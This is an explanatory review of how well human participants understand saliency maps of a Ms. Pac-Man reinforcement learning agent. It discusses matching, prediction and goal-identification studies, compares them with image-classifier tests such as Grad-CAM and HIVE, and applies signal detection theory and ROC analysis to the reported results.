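# Do saliency maps help people understand a game-playing agent? Matching, prediction and signal-detection tests with human participants

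## What is a saliency map of an agent, and what would count as helping?

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input most influenced a computer program's decision. Researchers first drew such maps for image classifiers, to see which pixels led to a label such as "dog", and then applied the idea to agents. An agent is a program that observes a state, such as a game screen, and chooses an action; the screen then changes and the agent chooses again. The agent is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Nobody writes down the resulting strategy or can simply read it from the network's weights. A saliency map partly makes up for this by showing which parts of the screen most influenced the agent's choice at one moment of play. Only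 experiments with people can show whether seeing the map helps them understand the agent.

### An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man

Much of the evidence comes from *Ms. Pac-Man*, a maze game for the Atari 2600 console. The player steers Pac-Man (the shortened name most of the studies use) along corridors, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Atari Online's *Ms. Pac-Man* lists 10 points for a dot, 50 for an energy pill and 100 for a cherry, with fruit at later levels worth up to 5,000. An energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and while they are blue Pac-Man can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 points. The player starts with three lives and loses one whenever an ordinary ghost catches Pac-Man.

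For an agent playing this game, the state is the screen image, often the last few frames together so that movement is visible. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2017) lists nine actions: the four directions, the four diagonals, and "nowhere", which means pressing nothing and continuing the previous move. The reward is the change in the score.

A good move may pay off only later, so the agent's training aims at the sum of future rewards and not at the next reward alone. That sum, the return, shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

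R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a move to the right brings a dot at once, another dot one step later and an energy pill one step after that. Those three items contribute 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 50 = 59.5 points to the return. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the same definition. A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

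Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agent received a reward of zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. A ghost therefore lowers Q only by taking away Pac-Man's chance to collect more points, and a blue ghost can raise Q.

### Three ways to make a map

One way is to compute the gradient of Q with respect to the pixels. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, set it out as follows. Close to the current screen s₀, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates the network's output:

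Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s₀

Each pixel has one weight, and a large weight means that a small change in that pixel would change Q a lot. The calculation takes little compute, but the maps are hard to read. In Iyer and colleagues' example, the agent goes right and the map shows a vague region of the maze, with little to indicate which objects mattered or why right was the better choice. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the maps are poor because the gradient points towards whatever change in the pixels alters the output fastest, and that change need not resemble anything that could happen in the game.

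Their own method makes a change with a visible meaning and measures the effect. Take a frame I and a point (i,j) on it. Make a slightly blurred copy of the frame, A, and blend the two:

Φ(I,i,j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here M is a soft round mask, strongest at the chosen point and fading away from it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the original frame with one smudged spot. If the spot covers the ball in the game of Pong, the network gets less exact information about where the ball is. Greydanus and colleagues worked with actor-critic agents, which have two outputs: a set of action scores π, from which the agent draws its next action, and an estimate V of the return to expect from the current state. Each output gets its own map:

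S_π(i,j) = ½ ‖π(original) − π(smudged)‖²

S_V(i,j) = ½ (V(original) − V(smudged))²

Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 smudges. The scores, enlarged to the size of the screen, form a blue map for the actions and a red map for the value. Earlier work on image classifiers covered patches with a grey square, but a network may respond to the square's edges and colour rather than to the loss of what it covers.

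An object saliency map scores whole objects. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Iyer and colleagues used it in their tests with participants a year later. A program finds the objects by sliding small template pictures over the screen. It then paints over one object with the background colour, feeds the altered screen to the network, and takes the difference:

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s without the object, a)

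An object's w is positive if the object raises the expected return of the chosen action and negative if it lowers it, and the map shades each object according to its w. The sign is an advantage over the blur method, whose scores are squares and so never negative, which means that a ghost to flee and a cherry to chase can look equally bright. However, the object map depends on its templates, and an object they miss gets no mark, however much it affects the network's output. When Li and colleagues checked their template matching on 100 labelled Ms. Pac-Man screens, it made no false detections but found only 92% of the objects.

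The following example applies the formula to invented numbers. Pac-Man is in a corridor and can go left or right. A dot and an energy pill are to the right. A ghost is to the left, with a cherry behind it. The agent goes right.

| Object erased | Q(right) | w for going right | Q(left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | | 40 |
| energy pill | 70 | +50 | 35 |
| dot | 112 | +8 | 38 |
| cherry | 115 | +5 | 15 |
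| ghost | 150 | −30 | 190 |

The pill's w is 120 − 70 = +50, so the pill accounts for most of the appeal of going right. The ghost's w is 120 − 150 = −30, because Pac-Man can expect fewer points with a ghost behind it than without one, even when it is running away.

The last column, which is not part of the map, shows that the ghost decided the turn, although the pill has the larger w. Without the pill, the agent would still go right (70 against 35), but without the ghost, it would turn left for the cherry (190 against 150). The formula measures what an object contributes to the value of the chosen action and leaves out the alternatives. A viewer can therefore correctly identify the most heavily marked object but be wrong to take it as the reason for the move.

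### Recognising, predicting, diagnosing

Studies of saliency maps differ a good deal in which kind of understanding they test. The least demanding is recognition, tested by the matching task, in which people watch a clip of the game and then judge whether a given map came from it. In a prediction task, they say what the agent will do next. Diagnosis is harder still, because they must identify the goal that the agent's training rewarded (goal identification) or a flaw in how the agent plays. Iyer and colleagues tested recognition and prediction in a single 2018 study, and they describe recognition as a prerequisite for maps that explain behaviour. That seems right, since a person who cannot connect the map with the scene can get nothing else out of it. But passing the matching task implies very little about whether someone can predict what the agent will do or diagnose its goal or flaws.

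Suppose a map's shades were scrambled, so that every object stayed in its place but had some other object's w. Viewers could still match many such maps to the right clip from the positions of the ghosts and dots, even though the shades would give no accurate information about the agent's decision. People can therefore pass a matching task on layout alone, unless the non-matching maps come from clips that look much the same.

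To predict an action, the viewer has to infer a choice from the marks, and the example above shows how the marks may not be enough. People can also predict correctly without a map, since anyone who knows the game expects Pac-Man to run from a ghost, so a prediction score means little without a comparison group that saw no map. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as picking the action π(s) from the possible actions, given a state s and an explanation of the policy π in that state. They count ease of checking among its strengths. The weaknesses they note include that the answer may be easy to guess, and that the next action may reveal little about where the agent is heading, because agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal.

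A person can predict an agent's action without knowing its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and blue ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. When a ghost is close, the agent trained to eat dots and the one trained to survive may well make the same turn, so a participant could predict that turn every time without knowing which of the two is playing.

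A high prediction score can also hide an agent's flaws. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary Q-network agent with one that also received the positions of the objects as input. On 1,000 states from a human's game, the two agents chose the same action 98% of the time. In one of the remaining states, a ghost stood to the left of Pac-Man, and the ordinary agent went left, towards it. Its object saliency map highlighted a dot on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost. Someone who had learned to predict the better agent would have been right about the worse one in nearly every state in that sample, without learning about its mistake with the ghost. Li and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often a map exposes a flaw.

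People may also be able to diagnose a flaw in an agent without predicting any particular move. Greydanus and colleagues saw in their maps that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors, whose look changes as the dots disappear, and not to the ghosts or to Pac-Man. This led them to examine the rewards, where they found that there was no penalty for being caught. However, they had invented the method and were studying their own agents with access to the reward function, so a test with other people is needed to find out whether anyone else can do the same.

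### Measured and self-reported understanding

All of these tasks have a right answer, so researchers can score what participants do. Gyevnar and Towers call such measures objective and contrast them with subjective ones, in which participants rate their own understanding, confidence or trust. They care about "actionability", an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do, which ratings do not measure. Many studies collect both kinds. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues paid participants a 30-cent bonus for each Pac-Man agent they answered correctly about, and also asked them to respond to the statement "The videos helped me to recognize agent strategies". *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people inferred the moves of a decision tree, a branching set of if-then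 rules, in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be a poor guide to how well they do on a test of it. In October 2025 Towers and colleagues reported a test in which 100 participants used four kinds of explanation to pick an agent's goal from a list of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, and another was a sentence describing its next action. Participants rated their understanding almost identically for the two, at 3.56 and 3.50 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy was 53.0% with the videos and 28.7% with the sentences.

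Participants' confidence in individual answers tracked their accuracy only for some explanations. With the videos, participants were right in 55.9% of the answers they marked "confident" and 31.2% of those they marked "unconfident". With the sentences, the figures were nearly the same, at 29.7% and 28.6%. Researchers had to score the answers to find out which explanation gave people justified confidence. Ratings remain useful for learning what people prefer, and Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep using them alongside scored tasks.

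Most work on explainable reinforcement learning involves no human participants. A 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, found user studies in 16 of 74 papers, or about 22%, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports a similar rate of about 20% for explainable AI as a whole. Some of those 16 papers may not have scored people's answers, because a user study can consist of ratings alone. Wells and Bednarz had already singled out the lack of user studies as a limitation in their 2021 review of 25 studies of explainable reinforcement learning. Comparisons between methods are about as scarce. Saulières counts only 55 papers out of 238 that compare their explanations with those of another method.

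## Can people tell whether a map belongs to the clip they have just watched?

Iyer and colleagues ran their matching task in 2018 with 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020) described the same experiment more fully in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork*. The participants were in Human Factors classes, which deal with how people use machines. They were aged 20 to 29, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They did the matching task first and then a prediction task, and the two together took 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers projected the clips and maps, and participants wrote their answers on paper.

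Each trial of the matching task went as follows:

1. Participants watched a five-second clip of the agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man*, twice. The clip ended just after a crucial move, such as a turn to the right.
2. They then saw three frames of object saliency maps. The middle frame came from the moment of the decision, and the other two from before and after it.
3. They judged whether the maps accurately represented the clip.
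4. If they answered "match", they wrote down why Pac-Man had moved that way, for example to reach more pellets while avoiding a ghost from below.

Participants completed two training trials and then 20 test trials. The maps came from the clip participants had just watched in ten of the test trials and from a different clip, the distractor clip, in the other ten.

The maps did not look much like the game. They had no maze walls, and it was hard to tell what kind of object each mark stood for. They added shading to show which objects raised the value of the agent's move (dark) and which did not (light).

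On average, participants judged 61.0% of the test trials correctly, or about 12 of the 20, where guessing would give 10. The standard deviation was 14.0 points. With 40 participants, this makes the standard error of the average about 2.2 points, so 61% is five standard errors above the chance level and luck is a poor explanation for it. The margin is small, though. One rough way to judge its size is to suppose that on each trial a participant either recognised the right answer or guessed. The share of trials on which they recognised it is then

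k = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

which comes to (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.22, or between four and five trials out of 20. Real participants have hunches as well as certainties, but the formula is useful for comparing tests with different chance levels.

Iyer and colleagues concluded that people could link the maps with the game scenes. They cite an AUC of 0.81, which means a randomly chosen matching trial had an 81% chance of getting more "match" answers from the group than a randomly chosen non-matching one. The conclusion is fair for the group, but the average participant was wrong on nearly two trials in five.

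A master's thesis, Sundar (2018), *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, describes a "pilot" test of object saliency maps with human participants, which is the same experiment that Iyer and colleagues reported. Sundar co-authored their paper and says the pilot appeared there, and all the figures match, including the standard deviation. The evidence in all three accounts therefore comes from the same 40 people and the same 20 test trials. The thesis and the paper differ on which agent played the game. Sundar attributes the clips to an ordinary deep Q-network, and Iyer and colleagues to a version that also receives the objects' positions as input. This doesn't affect the 61%, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which is right.

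### Did participants improve with practice?

Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten test trials to 65.5% in the last ten, or about one more correct answer per person. Iyer and colleagues call this a learning effect and support it with a t-test, t(39) = 3.10. They report a p-value of 0.04, but that statistic corresponds to about 0.004. The difference is significant either way.

However, all participants saw the same clips in the same order, because the researchers projected a single random sequence to the group. Participants may have done better on the last ten trials because they had had more practice or because those clips were easier. The t-test supports the claim that other students would also do better on these last ten clips than on these first ten, but it cannot show which of the two explanations is right.

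Differences between clips could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose the accuracy on individual clips had a standard deviation of 20 points, with some clips obvious and others close to a coin toss. If someone split 20 such clips at random into two sets of ten, the typical gap between the sets would be

20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 9 points

and the gap in the experiment was exactly 9 points. The figure of 20 is an assumption, since Iyer and colleagues give no clip-by-clip accuracy for the matching task, but they did find large differences between clips in their prediction task. The random order may also have put more matching trials in one half than in the other, which would raise that half's score if participants leaned towards answering "match".

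Some real learning is plausible, because participants had only two training trials with an unfamiliar kind of picture. The cause of the rise matters because Iyer and colleagues suggest that a clearer tutorial and longer training might improve performance. If practice caused it, people could probably score above 61% after an hour with the maps, but if the later clips were easier, the rise is no reason to expect better scores from more training. The researchers could have tested this by showing half of the participants the clips in reverse order, so that each clip came early for one group and late for the other.

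### What the layout gives away

The meaning of a correct answer depends on the distractor clips. Iyer and colleagues chose distractors in which Pac-Man is in the same area as in the clip shown but moves differently, to stop participants from relying on his location alone and ignoring the movements and surroundings. If the distractors had come from anywhere in the game, participants could have rejected most of them by noticing that Pac-Man was in the wrong corner of the maze.

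But under this rule, participants can still use the rest of the layout as a cue. The ghosts keep moving and the remaining dots depend on the route Pac-Man has taken, so two clips will seldom look alike, even in the same part of the maze. A participant who remembers a gap in the dots above Pac-Man can reject a map that shows a full row there, regardless of how the map is shaded.

Participants might also be able to rule out maps from Pac-Man's movement alone, without reading the shading. The three frames come from before, during and after the crucial decision, and the distractor clips contain different movements by design. If Pac-Man moves up across the frames but the clip ended with a turn to the right, the maps are from another clip. The rule that removes the location shortcut may therefore create a new one, provided that the frames are far enough apart for the movement to be visible.

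It is hard to know whether participants used any of this. They explained their answers only when they chose "match", so there is no record of why they rejected a map. Iyer and colleagues also planned to compare the explanations with the maps, but they reported no figure for how well the two agreed. The low average suggests participants did not use the layout much, perhaps because the maps appeared after the clip ended and they had to remember where everything had been. But people who ignored the shading and partly remembered the ghosts could also have scored 61%.

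A later test also suggests that people can miss an easy cue. Lewis and colleagues repeated both tasks with 17 paid participants and the same game episodes, but replaced some of the materials with automatically written sentences. A typical sentence, "The Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot above her", names the direction of the move. Distractor clips contain different movements, so participants could often have spotted a mismatch from one word. Yet their scores did not differ significantly from those of the original 40 participants. If the spread of scores was the same as before, only a difference of about 8 points or more would have been significant. The sentences may therefore have helped a little, but the test would have clearly detected near-perfect scores.

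A simple control would keep the original clips and distractors but show some participants maps whose marks are all the same grey. If these participants also scored about 61%, the shading would have contributed nothing. This test would need more people than the original experiment had. If half of the 11 points above chance came from the shading, researchers would need about 100 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

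### Matching tests for image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have used a different kind of wrong answer. A classifier gives a score to every class it knows, so a single photo can have one map for "cat" and another for "dog". If the right and wrong answers both belong to the same photo, participants cannot use the layout to tell which is right.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) tested a new kind of map this way. The later layers of an image network contain coarse grids that record where certain visual patterns occur in the photo. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the chosen class's score responds to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurred patch over the part of the photo that supports that class. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, traces the gradient back to the pixels and drops negative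 values on the way. Its maps are sharp, but in one example from the paper the maps for the cat and the dog are indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two kinds of map to get one that is sharp and specific to the class.

The full-length version of *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a test using photos with exactly two labelled categories of object. The researchers used four methods to make pictures for 90 combinations of photo and category, with each picture made for one category. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two categories the pictures showed, and collected nine answers for each picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with an older method called Deconvolution and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation.

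Guided Backpropagation may have scored below the chance level through bad luck rather than because its pictures misled people. If the pictures for both categories look alike, workers can only guess, and workers who see the same picture may well make the same guess. With 90 combinations, the score could then easily be low by luck.

The score for Guided Grad-CAM is almost the same as the 61.0% for Ms. Pac-Man, and chance is 50% in both tests. But the Guided Grad-CAM workers could not have reached their score by noticing that the picture came from a different photo, so it is better evidence that people got information from the map itself. That information was fairly basic, because they only had to see whether the picture emphasized the cat or the dog. They did not have to judge whether the highlighted parts were a sensible basis for a decision.

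Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) made the choice harder by offering four maps in *HIVE*, a set of human tests for visual explanations. Each study had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk. In the distinction task, participants saw a photo with four heatmaps, each for a different class. These were either the model's four highest-rated classes or its top three and the true class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not recognise the object in the photo and pick its name without looking at the heatmaps. They also used photos of bird species, which most people cannot tell apart.

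Participants had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on the bird photos, they did so 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 25%. On ImageNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects and animals, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. People could often find the right class when the model had, but the maps barely helped them catch its mistakes.

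Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted. This is closer to the matching task, because participants have to connect a map with what the model did, whether or not the model was right. The table shows these results alongside those from the other two tests, with k from the formula above.

| Test | Wrong alternatives | Chance level | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
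| Iyer and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man (2018) | maps from another clip | 50% | 61.0% | 22% |
| Selvaraju and colleagues, Guided Grad-CAM (2016) | other category in the same photo | 50% | 61.2% | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues, birds, model right (2021) | three other maps of the same photo | 25% | 69.2% | 59% |
| birds, model wrong | same | 25% | 53.6% | 38% |
| ImageNet, model right | same | 25% | 48.0% | 31% |
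| ImageNet, model wrong | same | 25% | 35.6% | 14% |

The higher values for the bird photos do not prove that Grad-CAM maps are easier to understand than object saliency maps. Kim and colleagues' participants saw the photo and the maps together, while the Pac-Man participants compared the maps with a clip that had already ended. Values within HIVE also ranged from 14% to 59% for the same type of map, so the choice of pictures matters a great deal.

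People seem inclined to accept an explanation when they have nothing to compare it with, which is another reason to ask them to choose between maps instead of showing them one map and asking for a yes or no. In HIVE's separate agreement task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on the bird photos, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The Pac-Man task also showed one map at a time, although it asked whether the map fitted the clip, not whether the agent was right.

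*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague concepts on a fine scale and for hiding information that the model uses. These objections concern models that compare a photo with stored image patches, and they have little bearing on the choice between four heatmaps.

Participants may still be able to take a shortcut when all the alternative maps come from the same photo. HIVE also included BagNet, a classifier that produces a heatmap for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Participants could therefore have found the model's prediction by picking the reddest of the four maps, without considering which parts of the bird were red. But they were right only 50.4% of the time on the birds that the model classified correctly, probably because, as Kim and colleagues suggest, the four maps looked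 similar.

### A stricter distractor for Ms. Pac-Man

A stricter matching task for the agent's maps would show the same frame in both kinds of trial and change only the shading. It could shuffle the shades among the objects, so that neither the layout nor the overall darkness of the map can reveal the answer. But some shuffled maps look absurd to anyone who knows the game. If the ghost next to Pac-Man is the darkest object on the map, participants may reject the map because they expect ghosts to count against a move, without connecting the shading to the move they have just seen.

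Another way is to borrow the idea from the image tests and show the map for an action that the agent did not take. The altered screens that produce the map for "right" also provide the numbers for "left". The invented example from the previous section had a dot and an energy pill to the right of Pac-Man and a ghost and a cherry to the left. Subtracting the values in each column of that table gives two sets of weights:

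| Object | w for going right | w for going left |
|---|---|---|
| energy pill | +50 | +5 |
| dot | +8 | +2 |
| cherry | +5 | +25 |
| ghost | −30 | −150 |

The pill is the darkest object on the map for "right", and the cherry is the darkest on the map for "left". The ghost is the lightest on both. Someone who has just watched Pac-Man turn right should accept the first map and reject the second. They can't use the positions of the objects to decide, because these are the same on both maps. The second map also looks plausible, because it comes from the same network and would be the true map if Pac-Man had gone left. The researchers would have to scale the two maps to the same range of shades, or participants might use the difference in overall darkness as a cue, as they could have with BagNet.

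Participants could pass this version by checking whether the darkest object lies in the direction of the move. This takes only modest skill, but it does require reading the shading, which the 2018 task did not. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the two maps may be too alike for anyone to tell apart. Pac-Man can often turn back a moment after a poor move, so the values of "left" and "right" may be close and depend on the same objects. Researchers would need to measure how much the maps differ and leave out nearly identical pairs before running the test.

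## What do hit rates, false-alarm rates and ROC curves add to accuracy?

Participants in the 2018 Ms. Pac-Man study answered 61% of the matching trials correctly, but that figure does not show which mistakes they made. Someone who accepts nearly every map can get the same score as someone who rejects nearly every map. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on uncertain evidence, separately measures how well people tell two cases apart and which answer they tend to give.

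### Four outcomes and two measures

One of the two cases counts as the signal. In the matching task, the signal is a map that really comes from the clip, and each answer has one of four outcomes:

| | Participant answers "match" | Participant answers "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Map comes from the clip | hit | miss |
| Map comes from another clip | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of matching trials on which a participant answers "match". The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-matching trials on which the participant answers "match". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no information.

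The theory supposes that every trial gives the participant some sense of how well the map fits the clip. This sense is stronger on average when the map is the right one, but it varies, so a wrong map sometimes seems to fit better than a right one. The participant answers "match" whenever the fit seems good enough, and different people set that threshold in different places. In the simplest version, the sense of fit follows two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, one for each kind of trial. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

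d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart has a d′ of 0. Response bias is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the two centres:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A negative c means that the participant leans towards "match", and a positive c means a leaning towards "no match".

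The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows why the distinction matters, using a memory test for faces. One person recognises 84% of the faces from an earlier list and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% but wrongly accepts 50%. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, which makes the second person's memory look worse. Yet d′ is about 2 for both, and they differ only in bias, with c at 0 for one and about −1 for the other. (The entry's printed formula for c lacks the minus sign, but its own example needs it.)

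The formulas break down if a participant gets every trial of one kind right or wrong, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an answer to the count and one trial to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this version:

H* = (hits + 0.5) / (number of signal trials + 1)

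and the same for false alarms. With the ten matching trials of the Pac-Man task, a perfect ten becomes 10.5/11, or 0.955. This would come up now and then, since a participant with a true hit rate of 0.75 has about a 6% chance of getting all ten.

The correction makes it possible to compute d′ but doesn't make the estimate precise. For someone with H = 0.61 and F = 0.39, ten trials of each kind give d′ a standard error of about 0.57, which is as large as d′. A single participant's value would therefore mean very little, although an average over 40 participants would be much steadier. OECS recommends changing the experiment, such as by adding trials, if many participants have rates of 0 or 1.

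### What 61% leaves open

The task had equal numbers of matching and non-matching trials, so accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate:

accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

Setting this to 0.61 gives H − F = 0.22. Any pair of rates with that difference fits the published result, including all of these:

| Participant's leaning | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
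| none | 0.61 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.56 | 0 |
| towards "match" | 0.75 | 0.53 | 61% | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| towards "no match" | 0.47 | 0.25 | 61% | 0.60 | +0.37 |
| strongly towards "match" | 0.97 | 0.75 | 61% | 1.21 | −1.28 |

A moderate bias toward accepting or rejecting maps hardly changes d′, so 61% accuracy is a reasonable guide to sensitivity unless participants accepted or rejected almost everything. But accuracy doesn't measure bias, so it hides the difference between the people in the second and third rows. One would accept a map from the wrong clip more than half the time, and the other only a quarter of the time.

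The procedure may have pushed participants towards "no match". Only a "match" answer required a written explanation, so an unsure participant could save effort by rejecting the map. People in Kim and colleagues' study of image classifiers readily accepted explanations of wrong predictions, so participants were probably also inclined to answer "match". The published figures don't show which tendency was stronger, because Iyer and colleagues compared the hit and false-alarm rates in a statistical test but did not print the rates. Requiring a written explanation after either answer would make the effort equal.

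### How 40 people became one ROC curve

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Drawing one requires a score for each case, not just a yes or no. At a very strict threshold, no case passes and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, more cases pass, until both rates reach 1. If the scores carry no information, the two rates rise equally and the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5. Perfect scores give an AUC of 1.

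The Pac-Man participants gave only yes-or-no answers, so Iyer and colleagues treated all 40 as a single judge:

1. For each of the 20 clips, they took the percentage of participants who answered "match" as the clip's score.
2. They set a threshold, such as 60%, and counted every clip above it as a "match" by the group.
3. They worked out the group's hit rate from the ten matching clips and its false-alarm rate from the ten non-matching ones.
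4. They repeated this for other thresholds and plotted the results.

The AUC of 0.81 means that the matching clip had the higher percentage in about 81 of the 100 (10 × 10) possible pairs of one matching and one non-matching clip, counting each tie as half.

That figure describes the crowd, and an individual's AUC would be much lower. Under the bell-curve model,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. An unbiased person with 61% accuracy has a d′ of 0.56 and so an AUC of about 0.65. This also has a practical meaning: such a person, shown the right map and a wrong one side by side, would pick the right one about 65% of the time.

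Rearranging the formula gives d′ = √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion in a test of whether language models can recognise AI-written text. The printed version mistakenly puts z(AUC) under the root sign, which would rule out the negative values that the study allows for. For the Pac-Man crowd, the conversion gives a d′ of 1.24, more than twice the individual's 0.56.

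The crowd does better because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that all clips were equally difficult, with each person having a 61% chance of accepting a right map and a 39% chance of accepting a wrong one. With 40 people, a clip's percentage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 40) = 0.077

and the difference between two clips would vary by √2 times as much, or 0.109. The average gap of 0.22 is about two of these standard deviations, so the right map would come out ahead in 98% of pairs. By the same calculation, ten people would give an AUC of about 0.84 and 100 people more than 0.99, although every one of them would still be right only 61% of the time. A pooled AUC therefore cannot be compared with an individual's, or with the AUC of a crowd of a different size.

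### The clips differed a great deal

The AUC would have been 0.98 if the clips had been equally difficult, but it was 0.81, so their difficulty varied. Reversing the calculation shows roughly how much. At an AUC of 0.81, the gap of 0.22 equals z(0.81) = 0.88 standard deviations of the difference between two clips. That standard deviation is therefore 0.22/0.88 = 0.25, and the standard deviation for single clips is 0.25/√2, or about 0.18. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.077. Because variances add, differences in difficulty contribute a standard deviation of √(0.18² − 0.077²), or about 0.16.

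Among clips of the same kind, then, the true share of "match" answers had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If the average hit rate was 61%, then for roughly a third of the correct maps, fewer than 45% or more than 77% of people would have answered "match". The previous section's estimate that easier clips alone could explain the 9-point rise in accuracy was based on an assumed spread of 20 points. The ROC result implies an observed spread of about 18 points, so the assumption was realistic.

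Iyer and colleagues report that participants answered "match" more often on matching trials, with t(18) = 2.91. The 18 degrees of freedom show that they compared clips rather than people, since two groups of ten clips give 20 − 2 = 18. The t statistic is the difference in means divided by its standard error, so a difference of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.076 and a standard deviation between clips of 17 percentage points. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.82. The t-test agrees with the ROC curve, but both use the same 20 percentages, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence.

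A t of 2.91 with 18 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.009, but the paper prints "p < 0.001". The result is still significant at the usual 5% level, though this misprint, unlike the one in the test for learning, makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Clips are a sample too

The researchers wanted to know whether people can match maps to play in general, and not only to these 20 clips. Another 20 clips would have given a different result, just as another 40 students would have. The AUC is uncertain for this reason. Its 100 pairs are not 100 separate observations, because each clip appears in ten of them. A standard approximation, with A for the AUC and ten clips of each kind, takes account of this:

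SE² = [A(1 − A) + 9(Q₁ − A²) + 9(Q₂ − A²)] / 100

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the chance that two random matching clips both score above the same non-matching one, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the chance that one matching clip scores above two random non-matching ones. For A = 0.81, the standard error is 0.10. The range within two standard errors runs from about 0.61 to a perfect 1, so the data are compatible with a crowd that was barely useful and with one that was almost always right.

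The 61% score has the same problem. The standard error of 2.2 points in the previous section includes only variation among participants. With only variation among clips, it is half of the 0.076 above, or 3.8 points. Including both gives about 4 points, so the score is less than three standard errors above chance instead of five, and the plausible range is about 53% to 69%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is much less certain than it appears from variation among participants alone.

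A better test would need more clips, because 20 clips that vary this much would leave a standard error of about 3.5 points even with thousands of participants. The later test by Lewis and colleagues added 17 people but reused the game episodes, so it could not show whether the result holds for other moments of play.

A mixed model handles people and clips together. For the matching task, it could take this form:

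z(chance of answering "match") = −c + d′x + person's leaning + (person's extra sensitivity × x) + clip's pull

Here x is +½ on matching trials and −½ on non-matching ones. Without the last three terms, the equation restates the definitions of d′ and c. Those terms are random effects: the model treats the people and clips in the study as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies, so the uncertainty of d′ reflects both sources of variation. Allowing for variation among people matters too, because guessing and luck alone would give scores on a 20-trial test a standard deviation of about 11 points. The observed value was 14.0, which implies real differences between participants with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

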